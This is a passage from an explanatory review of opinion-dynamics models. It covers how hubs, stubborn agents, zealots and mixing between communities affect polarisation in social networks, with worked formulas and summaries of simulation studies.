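This does not contradict the two-community result, partly because the two results come from varying different properties. Pham and colleagues change the number of ties per agent, whereas q is the share of ties that cross between communities. If all agents double their ties and keep the same proportion outside their community, the network becomes denser but q stays the same.

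Mixing also has a different effect under the two update rules. In the reinforcement calculation, a neighbour from the other side pulls an extremist back towards neutral, but under the rule of Pham and colleagues that neighbour has no effect. Another illustration worked out for this text applies their rule to two large communities, one mainly left and one mainly right, with p = 0.7 and ε = 0.1. The share of centrists is 25% and the polarisation score is 0.75 at every value of q, so mixing does not change how polarised the population is. But any mixing above zero dissolves the echo chambers by gradually spreading leftists and rightists over both communities. At q = 0.05, the match between opinion and community halves about every 40 time units.

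The simulations of Pham and colleagues only partly explain how polarisation begins, because both camps already exist at the start, with 45% leftists and 45% rightists. Without random changes of opinion, a side that dies out can't return, because centrists join a side only by meeting one of its members. In a finite population the two-sided state is therefore temporary, much as in the model of Baumann and colleagues.

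Thurner, Hofer and Korbel (2025), in *Why more social interactions lead to more polarization in societies*, reached a similar conclusion with a model that combines homophily and social balance, the tendency to befriend friends' friends and be hostile to friends' enemies. Polarisation jumps once the number of ties passes a critical value. *Balance and fragmentation in societies with homophily and social balance* describes an earlier model of this type and suggests why. People with more ties have more triangles of acquaintances to keep consistent, and the more triangles they try to keep consistent, the more likely society is to split into clusters that are friendly inside and hostile to one another. Here, too, a tie to the other side can be hostile, so extra ties do not necessarily moderate people's opinions.

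Thurner and colleagues connect their result to history, reporting that the number of close social connections has at least doubled over the past two decades while many Western countries have become more polarised. Völker, Corten and Mollenhorst (2026), in *More social interactions, more polarization?*, dispute the evidence for this link. Górski, Vaccario and colleagues (2026), in *More connections, higher polarization*, also doubt that close friendships have increased, noting that other researchers describe a "friendship recession". They propose that weak ties have multiplied instead, and that people form these ties more by status than by a wish for consistency among their friends. In data from Spanish schools, networks with a larger share of weak ties had more status hierarchies, and the more hierarchical networks were more polarised. However, their measure of polarisation counts triangles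 with two or three hostile ties, so it captures dislike between pupils, which need not involve any difference of opinion.

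## Do hubs pull a network together or apart?

In the two-community calculations, all agents had equal reach. On real platforms, a few accounts have thousands of times more followers than most, and many people suspect them of dividing everyone else. In simulations, a hub's effect depends first on whether it updates its own opinion. A hub that updates like everyone else tends to help the network agree. A single hub that never updates eventually brings the whole network to its opinion, at least under averaging. Lasting division under averaging requires hubs that never update and hold opposed opinions, and even they often fail to produce two camps. As before, worked examples without a named source are illustrations calculated for this text.

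### Hubs that listen

Suppose all ties are mutual and each agent replaces its opinion with the plain average of its neighbours' opinions. Now multiply every agent's opinion by its degree and add up the results. After one round, agent i contributes its degree $d_i$ times the average of its neighbours, which is simply the sum of its neighbours' opinions. Across the whole network, each opinion $x_j$ then appears once for every neighbour of j, or $d_j$ times in all:

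$$\sum_i d_i\, x_i(t+1) = \sum_i \sum_{j \sim i} x_j(t) = \sum_j d_j\, x_j(t)$$

Here j ~ i means that j is a neighbour of i. The degree-weighted total therefore never changes. Once everyone agrees on an opinion c, the total is c times the sum of the degrees, so

$$c = \sum_i \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}\, x_i(0)$$

An agent's weight in the final consensus is its degree divided by the sum of all degrees. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, derive the same result and show that it still holds if every agent gives the same share of attention to its own current opinion.

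For example, suppose a hub has 50 ties and 100 other agents have four ties each on average. The degrees add up to 450, so the hub has a weight of 50/450, or 0.11, and an ordinary agent has about 0.009. If the hub starts at +1 and everyone else at 0, the hub drops to 0 after one round because all its neighbours were neutral, while those neighbours rise to around +0.25. The whole network eventually settles at +0.11, so an extreme hub that updates its opinion from its neighbours' can shift the consensus but cannot prevent it.

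A hub can, however, make the consensus wrong. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied agents who start with independent, noisy estimates of a true value. If ties are mutual and agents pay equal attention to all their neighbours, the consensus approaches the truth as the network grows, unless some agent keeps a non-vanishing share of all the ties. In that case, the agent's error persists in the consensus.

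On platforms where users can follow others without being followed back, degree alone no longer determines influence. In general, agents are influential if influential agents listen to them (*Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, 2025). A hub's influence also depends on how much it listens to others. Suppose each ordinary agent gives a share *a* of its attention to the hub, and the hub gives a share *b* of its attention to ordinary agents and the rest to its own current opinion. The hub's weight in the consensus is then *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 0.05, this weight is about 0.05 if the hub listens only to others (*b* = 1), but about 0.83 if it gives them 1% of its attention (*b* = 0.01).

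### Why unequal networks can agree more easily

Plain averaging always ends in agreement on a connected network, so it can't show whether hubs make agreement easier to reach. Ojer, Starnini and Pastor-Satorras (2025), in *Social Network Heterogeneity Promotes Depolarization of Multidimensional Correlated Opinions*, used a model in which agents also stay attached to their original opinions. It covers two topics at once and represents an agent's pair of opinions as a direction on a compass, the angle θ:

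$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \lambda \sum_j a_{ij} \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i) + \sin(\varphi_i - \theta_i)$$

The first term pulls agent i towards its neighbours with strength λ ($a_{ij}$ is 1 if i and j share a tie and 0 otherwise). The second pulls it back towards its preferred direction φ. Half the agents prefer one direction and half prefer the opposite one. When λ is small, agents keep to their preferred directions and the population remains polarised. When λ exceeds a threshold, they start to turn towards a shared direction halfway between the two.

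Ojer and colleagues calculated that the threshold is roughly 1/Λ, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of ties. If all agents have ten ties, Λ is 10 and the predicted threshold is 0.1. A hub with k ties raises Λ to at least √k, so a hub with 2,500 ties lowers the predicted threshold to 0.02 or less. In scale-free networks, the threshold approaches zero as the network grows.

Simulations on 25 real social networks of about 1,000 to 3 million users supported this. Networks with more unequal degrees tended to have lower thresholds. In another experiment, Ojer and colleagues started with 10,000 agents who had ten ties each and gradually moved ties from less connected agents to better connected ones. The number of ties stayed the same, but the threshold fell until it levelled off. With λ fixed at 0.03, the population reached consensus only once the network was unequal enough.

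The proposed explanation is that hubs are exposed to opinions from across the whole network. An agent with three ties may be exposed to only one side, but a hub with hundreds of ties is exposed to something close to the average opinion. Hubs therefore settle near the consensus first, then pull their many neighbours towards it. The final opinions fit this account. Just above the threshold, the agents with the most ties were closest to the consensus, while those with few ties had barely moved.

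Part of the effect probably comes from how the model adds up influence. The first term sums over neighbours instead of averaging, so an agent with 500 ties is subject to up to 500 pulls from neighbours but only one towards its original opinion. The model therefore makes hubs the least stubborn agents. In Friedkin and Johnsen's formula, however, a hub can be as attached to its original opinion as any other agent. Real influencers may well be more attached to theirs than most people, because their audience expects a particular opinion from them.

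The benefit also depends on hubs disagreeing with one another at the start. When Ojer and colleagues gave the best-connected agents one opinion and the least-connected agents the opposite one, the threshold rose by a factor of up to about 15. Hubs in these networks have many ties to other hubs, so they mostly heard their own opinion and no longer heard a representative sample of the population's views. The increase was largest in the most unequal networks, which otherwise reach agreement most easily.

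### One hub that never listens

If one hub is fixed at +1 and everyone else averages, the hub's neighbours average in +1 every round, so they rise above the lowest opinion in the network. Their own neighbours rise a round later, and the effect spreads outwards. By the time it reaches the most distant agent, the largest gap to the hub has shrunk by some fixed fraction. As this repeats, the gap shrinks towards zero, because no other agent holds on to its starting opinion.

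Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, prove that a stubborn agent also wins everyone over when each agent's opinion at any moment is a random yes or no. Such agents are common in follower networks, because an account that follows nobody isn't exposed to other accounts' opinions. Fraiman, Lin and Olvera-Cravioto (2024), in *Opinion dynamics on directed complex networks*, treat such accounts as stubborn agents for this reason.

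Ghaderi and Srikant show that a single agent with any lasting attachment to its original opinion eventually converts a connected network of agents who have none, even if it is neither a hub nor completely stubborn. The time this takes depends on the network and on how stubborn the agent is. In a group of 101 agents who all know one another, the paper's formulas give about 100 rounds for the disagreement with a fully stubborn agent to shrink by 63%. If that agent instead gives its original opinion only 1% of the weight, the same reduction takes more than 10,000 rounds. Around a ring of 101 agents, even a fully stubborn agent may need up to 2,550 rounds. Total conversion therefore happens only in the very long run, and in practice a hub's many direct listeners matter mainly because they speed it up.

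A lone stubborn hub with an extreme opinion radicalises the population but doesn't polarise it. The standard deviation of opinions may rise at first, because the hub's neighbours move before everyone else, but it then falls to zero. Other update rules limit the hub's influence. With anchored averaging, agents who keep some attachment to their original opinions never fully convert, and under bounded confidence, agents whose opinions are too far from the hub's ignore it.

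### Two stubborn hubs with opposite opinions

With one stubborn hub at +1 and another at −1, averaging can no longer end in consensus. To find where an ordinary agent ends up, imagine a walker who starts at that agent and repeatedly moves to a random neighbour until it reaches one of the two hubs. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a walk from agent i reaches the +1 hub first. The agent's final opinion is

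$$x_i = p_i \times (+1) + (1 - p_i) \times (-1) = 2p_i - 1$$

This works because final opinions and the walk's expected end values satisfy the same equations. When opinions stop moving, each ordinary agent's opinion equals the average of its neighbours' opinions. A walk ends at +1 or −1, and its expected end value from an ordinary agent also equals the average of the expected end values from that agent's neighbours, because the first step goes to one of them at random. Both quantities are fixed at +1 and −1 at the hubs, and on a connected network these conditions have only one solution, so the ordinary agents' starting opinions have no lasting effect.

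In the six-agent network from the first section, suppose H is fixed at +1 and E at −1. A walk from A or B can't reach E without passing through H, so A and B end at +1. A walk from C or D is equally likely to reach H or E first, so C and D end at 0. If A is fixed at +1 instead of H, B ends at +0.6, H at +0.2, and C and D at −0.4. The average opinion falls from +0.33 to 0 because A, unlike H, doesn't connect the two communities.

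Most of a population can gather around a shared average opinion even when two hubs remain far apart. In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010) studied random pairwise meetings, under which opinions keep fluctuating around a long-run average. They proved that in large networks most ordinary agents have nearly the same long-run average, provided that stubborn agents have a small share of all ties and a random walk's position soon barely depends on where it started. The result covers many random, small-world and scale-free networks. If two stubborn hubs in such a network hold opinions of +1 and −1 and have 50 and 10 ties respectively, random walks reach the larger hub first about five times in six, so ordinary agents average about +0.67. With equally connected hubs, they average about 0. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that individual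 opinions can still fluctuate almost independently around the shared average.

### Where the stubborn agents sit

Baumann, Sokolov and Tyloo (2019), in *A Laplacian Approach to Stubborn Agents*, worked out how the positions of stubborn agents affect the outcome. The Laplacian is a table of each agent's degree and ties that describes how differences even out across a network. In their model, agents' opinions continuously move towards those of their neighbours, and stubborn agents are also pulled towards a fixed bias with strength κ. When κ is finite, two opposed stubborn agents partly moderate each other.

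An ordinary agent ends up on the side of whichever stubborn agent is closer in "resistance distance". This treats each tie as an electrical resistor, so two agents are close if many short routes connect them, not just one. The final opinion of agent i, with stubborn agents a and b biased towards +P and −P, is

$$x_i = \frac{\kappa P}{2}\left(\Omega_{bi} - \Omega_{ai}\right)$$

where $\Omega_{ai}$ is a version of the resistance distance between a and i that takes account of the stubborn agents. Hubs tend to be close to everyone by this measure. In an example on a scale-free network, the stubborn agent on the largest hub won most of the population, while its opponent at the edge attracted only agents nearby. This was a single network, however, and the systematic tests used networks with fairly even degrees.

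Those tests used networks of 50 agents and about 200 ties, and averaged results over every possible pair of stubborn agents and 5,000 networks per setting. More pronounced communities increased both the variance of opinions and the gap between the two stubborn agents. Random shortcuts in small-world networks reduced both. The gap also narrowed when Baumann, Sokolov and Tyloo randomly rewired a friendship network of 70 school pupils from three classes.

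When the stubborn agents have unequal positions in the network, the population tends to lean towards one side instead of polarising. The formula for the variance of opinions subtracts the square of the average opinion, so for a given distance between the stubborn agents, opinions vary less if one of them dominates. In networks with very pronounced communities, the average opinion was close to neutral because each stubborn agent typically won over its own community.

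### A few zealots or many

The studies so far involve one or two stubborn agents. *Do zealots increase or decrease the polarization in social networks?* (Shekatkar, 2019) varied their number from none to the whole population. Agents hold +1, −1 or a neutral 0, and in each round each agent adopts the majority opinion among itself and its neighbours. The stubborn agents, called zealots, never change once they hold +1 or −1.

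Shekatkar compared two initial conditions. In the random condition, every agent starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability, so zealots hold fixed opinions from the first round. In the seed condition, all agents start neutral except two with opposite opinions, which then spread. A zealot that starts neutral takes whichever opinion reaches it first and keeps it.

The polarisation index is the product of two scores. The first, R, is 1 when the two opinions are equally common and 0 when everyone agrees. The second, r, measures how strongly ties tend to join agents with the same opinion, and is about 0 when opinions are scattered at random. The index is therefore high only when the two camps are similar in size and their members mostly have ties to their own side.

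Most of the simulations used networks with about 5,000 agents and no built-in communities, with 1,000 runs per setting. When Shekatkar chose zealots at random in dense networks with random initial conditions, polarisation first rose with their number and then fell to zero. In sparse networks, it only fell. With seed initial conditions, random zealots did not affect polarisation in networks with hubs, but in dense networks without hubs they raised it modestly before it levelled off.

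He then made the best-connected agents zealots first. With random initial conditions, polarisation rose sharply with only a few zealots, then declined almost linearly as he added more. It peaked at a much smaller number of zealots than when he placed them at random. With seed initial conditions, polarisation again rose only modestly at first, and adding more zealots after that had no visible effect.

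The rise and fall comes from changes in the two scores. In a dense network without zealots, one opinion usually takes over, so both R and r are near zero. Initial opinions are random, so a few high-degree zealots will be split roughly equally between the two sides. Each influences many neighbours, so neither opinion can take over, and R rises quickly. The other agents still follow their local majority, so like-minded agents cluster together and r is high. But zealots keep their randomly assigned opinions whatever their neighbours think, so as more are added, opinions become more scattered and r falls. If every agent is a zealot, the two opinions are still equally common, but agents with the same opinion are no more likely to be connected than by chance.

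The fall at high numbers therefore reflects a loss of echo chambers more than a return to agreement. The experiment also doesn't test putting all the stubborn hubs on the same side, which would presumably help one opinion take over in a dense network.

### When agents move away from a hub

Under some update rules, a hub can repel its audience. In *A Novel Dynamic Epidemic Model for Successive Opinion Diffusion in Social Networks*, Han, Renckens and colleagues (2025) adapted a model of how rumours spread. Two influencers with fixed opinions of −1 and +1 each release one rumour per round. Ordinary agents who hear a rumour approve or reject it, and may then spread it, refute it or stay silent. Approval moves an agent's opinion towards the rumour's position and rejection moves it away. Ties between agents strengthen when their opinions are similar and weaken when they differ.

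Each simulation had 100 agents and ran for 150 rounds. Over 100 runs (the paper's list of settings gives 500), opinions formed three clusters, one leaning towards each influencer and one in the middle. The more two agents' opinions differed, the weaker their tie tended to be (correlation −0.56). With a single influencer at −1, Han and colleagues expected a skewed population but found a symmetric one, which was also the least polarised. They suggest that a lone influencer starts too far from most agents and repels more of them than it attracts.

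The approval formula helps explain the symmetry. An agent with opinion x approves a rumour at +1 with probability (1 + x)/2 and rejects a rumour at −1 with the same probability, and either response moves its opinion upwards. Both influencers therefore mainly amplify whatever leaning an agent already has. Removing one reduces the number of rumours but doesn't change the direction in which the agent's opinion moves. The influencers aren't hubs in the usual sense, because the simulation picks them at random and gives them no extra ties. Unlike other agents, they produce all the rumours and never listen.

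In *The Effect of Charismatic Influencers on Societal Polarization*, Betts, Bliuc and Cristea (2023) found that a lone extremist had the opposite effect. In their simulation, agents with similar opinions attract one another and agents with very different opinions repel one another, so the population polarises even without an influencer. Adding one extreme influencer always sped this up, especially if it appealed to agents with a wide range of opinions. A neutral influencer with narrow appeal also sped it up, because it mostly pushed agents away from the centre. Only a neutral influencer with broad appeal slowed it down. These results concern the speed of polarisation that would have happened anyway, and they depend on the assumption that agents with very different opinions repel one another.

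### Separate audiences

Without repulsion, whether two stubborn hubs divide a population depends largely on who listens to them. Suppose the hubs are fixed at +1 and −1, and ordinary agents give a share f of their attention to hubs and the rest evenly to one another. If every ordinary agent splits f equally between the two hubs, all the ordinary agents settle at 0. If half of them give all of f to one hub and the other half give it all to the other, the halves settle at +f and −f. The hubs are equally extreme, stubborn and popular in both cases.

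With f = 0.1, even completely separate audiences end only 0.2 apart, because conversations with everyone else bring them back towards the middle. A platform that boosts the hubs' posts could raise f without adding any ties, and partly separate communities could weaken the audiences' moderating effect on each other. Under averaging, a hub with an extreme opinion can polarise a network only if it listens very little, faces an opposed hub of comparable influence, and has an audience that hears much more from it than from its opponent.

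## What happens when extreme hubs sit in partly separate communities?

Place a stubborn hub at +1 in one community and a stubborn hub at −1 in another of equal size. Each ordinary agent gives a share h of its attention to its own community's hub, a share q to ordinary agents in the other community, and the rest to ordinary agents in its own. The two communities mirror each other, so their ordinary agents hold +x and −x. Once averaging has settled, an agent in the first community satisfies

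$$x = h + q\,(-x) + (1-h-q)\,x$$

and therefore

$$x = \frac{h}{h+2q}$$

With h = 0.1, x is 0.83 at q = 0.01, 0.50 at q = 0.05 and 0.14 at q = 0.3.

At q = 0, each community adopts its own hub's opinion, as it would with any lone stubborn hub. Otherwise only the ratio of q to h matters, so a platform that doubles both leaves the final opinions unchanged. Hearing the opposing hub also reduces polarisation. If agents give it a share g of their attention, they settle at (h − g)/(h + g + 2q), which for g = 0.05 and q = 0.05 is 0.20 instead of 0.50. Under averaging, more mixing always brings the communities closer together, so polarisation is greatest when they are completely separate.

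### When opponents repel each other

A different update rule can reverse part of this result. Suppose the hubs hold opinions of +0.8 and −0.8, while ordinary agents start close to neutral and follow an attraction-repulsion rule with a tolerance of 1. All opinions must stay between −1 and +1. The attention shares are unchanged, with h = 0.1.

| Mixing q | Final x under averaging | Final x with repulsion beyond a distance of 1 |
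|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.005 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

When q is small but not zero, the other community has little influence on agents, and their own hub pulls their opinions past 0.5. The two camps are then more than 1 apart, so each contact between them pushes both further out, even beyond their hubs. When q exceeds 0.03, contact with the other community keeps agents below 0.5, so the repulsion never starts. At q = 0, agents meet no opponents, so they stop at their hub's opinion.

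The peak at low mixing therefore occurs only with repulsion and with hubs less extreme than ±1. If the hubs were at ±1, complete separation would already produce the maximum. The location of the peak depends on how much attention the hubs get. If h were four times as large, the whole range would stretch to values of q four times as large.

### Influencers in a moderate population

A similar peak appears in a much more detailed simulation. Donkers and Ziegler (2025), in *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks*, built an artificial platform on which agents post, read a feed and follow one another. They designed it so that language models could write the posts and people could take part, but they mostly switched the language models off for the experiments described here. Instead, agents who read a post registered its author's exact opinion.

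Each simulation had 50 agents and ran for 100 steps, with five runs per setting. Most agents started between −0.1 and +0.1. Donkers and Ziegler added between 0 and 10 influencers on each side, with opinions of about +0.8 and −0.8. In every step an agent read up to eight posts, and each post changed its opinion according to

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + 0.01\,\tanh\!\left[d\,(d^2-\sigma^2)\right], \qquad d = x_i - x_j$$

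where $x_j$ is the opinion in the post and σ is the reader's tolerance. The tolerance was 1.0 in the influencer experiment, but it shrinks when agents with strong opinions read posts from their own side. For an agent at +0.8 who reads a moderate at +0.1, it falls to about 0.65. The moderate is 0.7 away, so the agent moves slightly further out. Donkers and Ziegler do not make their influencers stubborn, but the rule largely does it for them.

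It is less clear whether these influencers are also hubs. The network does contain hubs, because agents prefer to follow accounts that already have many followers, and well-connected agents tend to post more often. In their general description of the platform, Donkers and Ziegler mention high connectivity as a possible way to choose influencers. But for the influencer experiment, they specify only the influencers' number and opinions, and do not mention extra ties. It is safer to read the results as being about a vocal extreme minority, some of whom may be hubs.

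The program assigns agents to two communities by the sign of their starting opinion. When an agent looks for someone to follow, it considers members of the other community only with probability M. With two equal communities, q is roughly M/(1 + M), so M = 1 gives q = 0.5, where community no longer affects who follows whom.

Without influencers, the moderate population stayed moderate at every level of mixing (M). With influencers, polarisation on the Esteban-Ray index was highest when M was between about 0.3 and 0.7 (q of roughly 0.23 to 0.41) and each side had about six to ten influencers. When the communities were completely separate, the index levelled off at about 0.65 even with many influencers, compared with up to about 1.5 in the most polarised populations elsewhere in the study. At full mixing, polarisation was slightly lower than at intermediate levels.

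The index hides a much larger difference between partial and full mixing. With ten influencers per side and M = 0.5, nearly the whole population moved into two broad clusters around the influencers. At M = 1, the great majority of the other agents stayed near neutral, and the score remained high largely because 20 of the 50 agents were extremists to begin with. Full mixing therefore protected the moderates much better than the index suggests. (The formula that Donkers and Ziegler print for the index could not exceed about 0.002 with 50 agents, so they must have calculated something else, and the values are comparable only with one another.)

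A calculation with their update rule suggests why partial mixing was worst for moderates. An agent at +0.1 moves up by 0.0034 after a post from an influencer at +0.8, down by 0.0016 after one from an influencer at −0.8, and down by 0.0010 after a neutral post. At first, then, both sides' influencers attract it. If it reads six neutral posts and two from each side's influencers, it drifts back towards the centre. If three of the four influencer posts come from its own side instead, it drifts outwards. Once it passes about +0.19, the opposing influencers are outside its tolerance and also push it outwards. Partial mixing exposes agents to enough posts from their own side to start the drift and enough from the other side to reinforce it, whereas agents in a completely separate community see no opposing posts that could reinforce it.

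Donkers and Ziegler attribute the peak to friction between the two sides. They connect it to theories in which political groups define themselves against an opponent, and suggest that efforts to break up echo chambers may deepen polarisation. The simulation supports this only for populations in which people react to distant opinions by moving away from them, and laboratory evidence for that reaction is weak. The peak also needs many extremists. It was most pronounced with six to ten per side in a population of 50, or 24% to 40% of the total. Donkers and Ziegler cite estimates that extreme activists make up 10% to 15% of politically engaged people, which would be about three or four per side. They argue that algorithms can amplify extremists beyond their numbers, which is plausible, but the experiment increases the number of extremists instead of their reach.

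### The same rule without influencers

In another experiment, Donkers and Ziegler removed the influencers, spread the starting opinions evenly between −0.7 and +0.7, and varied both mixing and tolerance. At a tolerance of 0, agents moved away from every opinion that differed from their own, and polarisation rose with mixing to an index of around 1.5 at full mixing. With a tolerance of 1.4 or more, agents mostly reached consensus. Complete separation produced a moderate index of about 0.4 to 0.5 at nearly every tolerance.

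Full mixing does not dilute extremists here because agents with no tolerance are not drawn to centrist opinions either. Repulsion also grows with the distance between opinions, so an agent that leans slightly to one side moves away from the opposing extremists faster than from those on its own side. If it hears both equally, it ends up at its own side's extreme. In a completely separate community it hears only its own extremists, who push it back towards neutral. Donkers and Ziegler found three clusters in that case, one near each extreme and one in the middle.

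At a tolerance of 1.0, the peak returned to intermediate mixing, and populations with M of 0.1 or 0.2 depolarised. This result is hard to rely on because it conflicts with a third experiment, on the spread of starting opinions. Both experiments included a run with a tolerance of 1.0, opinions up to ±0.7 and M = 0.5, but polarisation rose in this experiment and fell in the third. Some of the mixing runs may have started from a wider range, since Donkers and Ziegler give ±1 as the starting range for their plots of the opinion distributions. That could explain the conflict, because in the third experiment, at a tolerance of 1.0, populations with opinions up to ±0.7 moved towards agreement while those with opinions up to ±0.8 or more split into two camps.

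### When agents choose whom to follow

So far the ties have been fixed. Donkers and Ziegler also let agents follow other agents whose posts appear in their feeds, dropping one existing tie at random for each new one. At the default settings, an agent has about an 18% chance of following an author whose opinion differs from its own by 0.1, and less than a 1% chance if the difference is 0.2.

The first simulations held opinions fixed. In a population split into two camps, with opinions 0.6 to 0.8 from neutral on either side, final modularity was about 0.4 to 0.5 when agents avoided opponents and about 0.2 when they readily followed them. In a population close to consensus, the network mostly kept its initial structure.

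In the next simulations, opinions and ties changed together, again with moderates and up to ten influencers per side. More influencers led to more polarisation and higher modularity, and polarisation again tended to peak at intermediate starting values of M. Even networks that began fully mixed became clearly segregated with five or more influencers per side. The highest modularity values are around 0.55, but the usual formula can't give more than 0.5 for two fixed communities, so the values are better read as a ranking than as exact scores.

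With roughly three to seven influencers per side, some populations separated into communities while their opinions remained fairly moderate, at an index of 0.6 to 0.8. The settings make this likely because an opinion difference of 0.2 is enough to stop agents from following each other, whereas moderates start to repel each other only at a distance of about 1. Communities can therefore separate long before opinions become extreme. A researcher who saw only the follower network could easily overestimate how far apart its members' opinions were.

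Donkers and Ziegler then varied the discovery rate, the share of posts in an agent's feed that come from accounts it doesn't follow. The effect depended on the number of influencers:

- With up to two per side, polarisation stayed low at every discovery rate.
- With three to six, a high discovery rate reduced it. Moderates could find the many other moderates instead of hearing mainly from the accounts they already followed.
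- With seven or more, a high discovery rate slowed polarisation and lowered the level it reached, but it was still rising after 100 steps.

More discovery made opinions less extreme but also left the network more divided. With ten influencers per side, polarisation was highest, above 1.4, when the discovery rate (the share of posts from outside an agent's ties) was at most 0.1, but modularity in the most polarised populations was only about 0.15 to 0.25. Modularity was highest, at around 0.5, with at least seven influencers per side and a discovery rate of 0.8 or more, where polarisation was about 0.8 to 1.1.

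Part of this trade-off follows from how agents form ties. They can follow only authors who appear in their feeds, so at a discovery rate of zero they meet almost nobody new and the network can hardly change. Discovery gives them the chance to sort themselves. On a platform where people find new accounts by other routes, such as search or friends' recommendations, the network might divide even at a low discovery rate. The starting network is also uncertain. Donkers and Ziegler describe it as "presumably" moderately or fully mixed.

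They conclude that discovery works as prevention but not as a remedy. The experiment doesn't quite test that, because it compares populations with few and many influencers and keeps the discovery rate fixed throughout each run. Testing whether late action fails would require raising the rate partway through a run.

Reactions to posts followed a similar pattern. In populations already split into two camps, agents who liked only posts they agreed with never liked one from the other side, whatever the mixing or discovery rate. The model made this almost certain, because the chance of a like becomes negligible once opinions differ by more than a few tenths. When agents could also respond to posts they opposed, the two sides interacted only if mixing and the tendency to argue were both high. Exposure to the other side can therefore increase without any visible exchange, and any exchange that does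 occur may be hostile.

### Stubborn dissenters inside a bubble

A community can also contain a stubborn agent who disagrees with it. Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2024), in *Do Stubborn Users Always Cause More Polarization and Disagreement?*, studied such dissenters with a version of Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, which has no repulsion. Each agent averages its original opinion, with weight k, and its neighbours' opinions, each with weight 1, so a higher k makes an agent more stubborn.

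For two communities with original opinions of +1 and −1, this gives the earlier result for anchored averaging in a simpler form. If each agent has c ties to the other community, opinions settle at +x and −x, where

$$x = \frac{k}{k+2c}$$

The formula is the same as the one for two hubs, except that attachment to one's original opinion replaces attention to the hub. The number of ties within each community does not appear in the formula, because all members of a community agree.

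Shirzadi and Zehmakan, however, measure polarisation and disagreement together, adding the squared distance of every opinion from the average to the squared difference across every tie. In the two-community model this sum is (1 + 2c)x² per agent. For stubborn agents it peaks at intermediate mixing, even though no agent repels another. With k = 10, it is 1 at c = 0, 2.8 at c = 4 and 0.8 at c = 50, while the polarisation part alone falls from 1 to 0.31 to 0.01. The first few ties between hostile communities create disagreement, but adding many more reduces it. A peak at partial mixing in another study might therefore come from the measure rather than from the agents' behaviour.

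To study dissenters, the researchers generated a network of 1,000 agents in two communities. Agents in the same community had a 0.30 probability of being tied, and the researchers varied the probability for agents in different communities. Original opinions centred on −0.5 in one community and +0.5 in the other. The researchers then picked the agents in each community whose opinions were most opposed to those around them, and raised these agents' stubbornness from 1 to 10.

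The dissenters reduced the combined index when the communities were well separated, because they pulled each community towards the centre when it would otherwise have settled near its own average. When there were more ties between the communities, the dissenters increased the index. Most agents in those networks were already close to neutral, so a stubborn agent with an extreme opinion mainly added its own distance from everyone else.

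The same dissenter in the same place can moderate a bubble or harden it, depending on the update rule. Under Donkers and Ziegler's rule, a community at +0.5 would be 1.3 away from a dissenter at −0.8, well outside a tolerance of 1.0, so the dissenter would push its neighbours towards more extreme opinions.

Shirzadi and Zehmakan also proved that making an agent with a neutral original opinion more stubborn lowers the combined index if the population's original opinions average zero and everyone else has a stubbornness of 1. The reduction is usually small. When they raised the stubbornness of 1% of the agents to 10 on five real social networks, the index fell by at most 0.2% if those agents were neutral, but rose by 0.7% to 18% if they were not.

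In the same test, an agent's number of ties made little consistent difference. On a Facebook network the index rose by 1.8% for poorly connected agents and 0.7% for well-connected ones, and on a network of German users of the streaming platform Twitch it rose by 15% and 18%, respectively. The hubs in this test were hardly stubborn, unlike those at the start of this section, so the result is not evidence against the idea that stubborn hubs are especially influential. As in the model of Ojer and colleagues, the hubs' many neighbours outweigh their original opinion. With k = 10, an agent with 490 ties gives its original opinion only 2% of the total weight. The original opinions were also random, with no bubbles, so the test does not show whether a well-connected dissenter inside a bubble would have more effect than a poorly connected one.

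### Extremists on the bridges

In the calculation with two hubs, every ordinary agent gives some attention to the other community. In many networks only a few agents do, and opinions can pass between the communities only through them. In the six-agent network from the first section, these agents are H in one community and C and D in the other. Suppose H is fixed at +1, C and D are fixed at −1, and the others average the opinions they hear. A and B hear only H and each other, so they end at +1. E hears only C and D, so it ends at −1. The population is then as polarised as it can be, despite a mixing of 0.25. If H, C and D were fixed at 0 instead, all six agents would end at neutral.

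Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *From Content Sharing to Opinion Shaping*, studied such bridges in a larger network. They combined Friedkin and Johnsen's rule with a model of how posts spread. One agent shares a post with all of its neighbours, and each neighbour reshares it with a fixed probability, exposing their own neighbours in turn. This chain of reshares is called a cascade. Readers respond to the opinions of the people who share the post, not to the post's content, and each reader updates only once per post.

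The network had 100 agents in two communities, with tie probabilities of 0.3 within a community and 0.01 between communities. An average agent therefore had about 15 ties inside its community and 0.5 outside it, so q was about 0.03. Even so, about 40 of the 100 agents were bridges, if every agent with a tie to the other community counts as one.

In one set of runs, the bridges started at +1 or −1, depending on their community, and everyone else started at 0. The result depended mainly on how stubborn the bridges were. Under the ordinary rule, without cascades, stubborn bridges kept their extreme opinions and the communities stayed apart. Bridges that were open to influence became more moderate, and the communities ended up mixed or only weakly separated. When all agents were equally open to influence, the result was in between, with several clusters closer together.

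Cascades made the outcome less predictable, because an opinion crosses to the other community only if a bridge happens to receive the post and share it. The communities' opinions stayed separate when few posts crossed or the bridges were stubborn. With a resharing probability of 0.5, some posts reached agents far from the bridges, and opinions could partly blend into a continuous range.

Neutral bridges between two extreme communities instead drew both sides towards the centre when there were no cascades. Cascades weakened this effect, again because posts did not reach both communities evenly. The two sides partly blended if the neutral bridges were stubborn, but stayed divided if the bridges were easily influenced. A stubborn bridge can therefore maintain a division if its own opinion is extreme, or reduce it if its opinion is neutral.

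The comparison between cascades and the ordinary rule probably exaggerates how well cascades preserve divisions. Biondi and colleagues compare opinions after posts from 15 starting agents with the ordinary rule's final equilibrium. In their model, an agent with 15 ties and a susceptibility of 0.6 moves only about 4% of the way towards the opinions it hears in each cascade, so even an agent reached by every post would not have moved very far. Some of the distance between opinions may remain only because the simulation stopped early. The result for stubborn extreme bridges doesn't have this problem, since it also holds at the ordinary rule's equilibrium.

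## Do feed recommenders create echo chambers?

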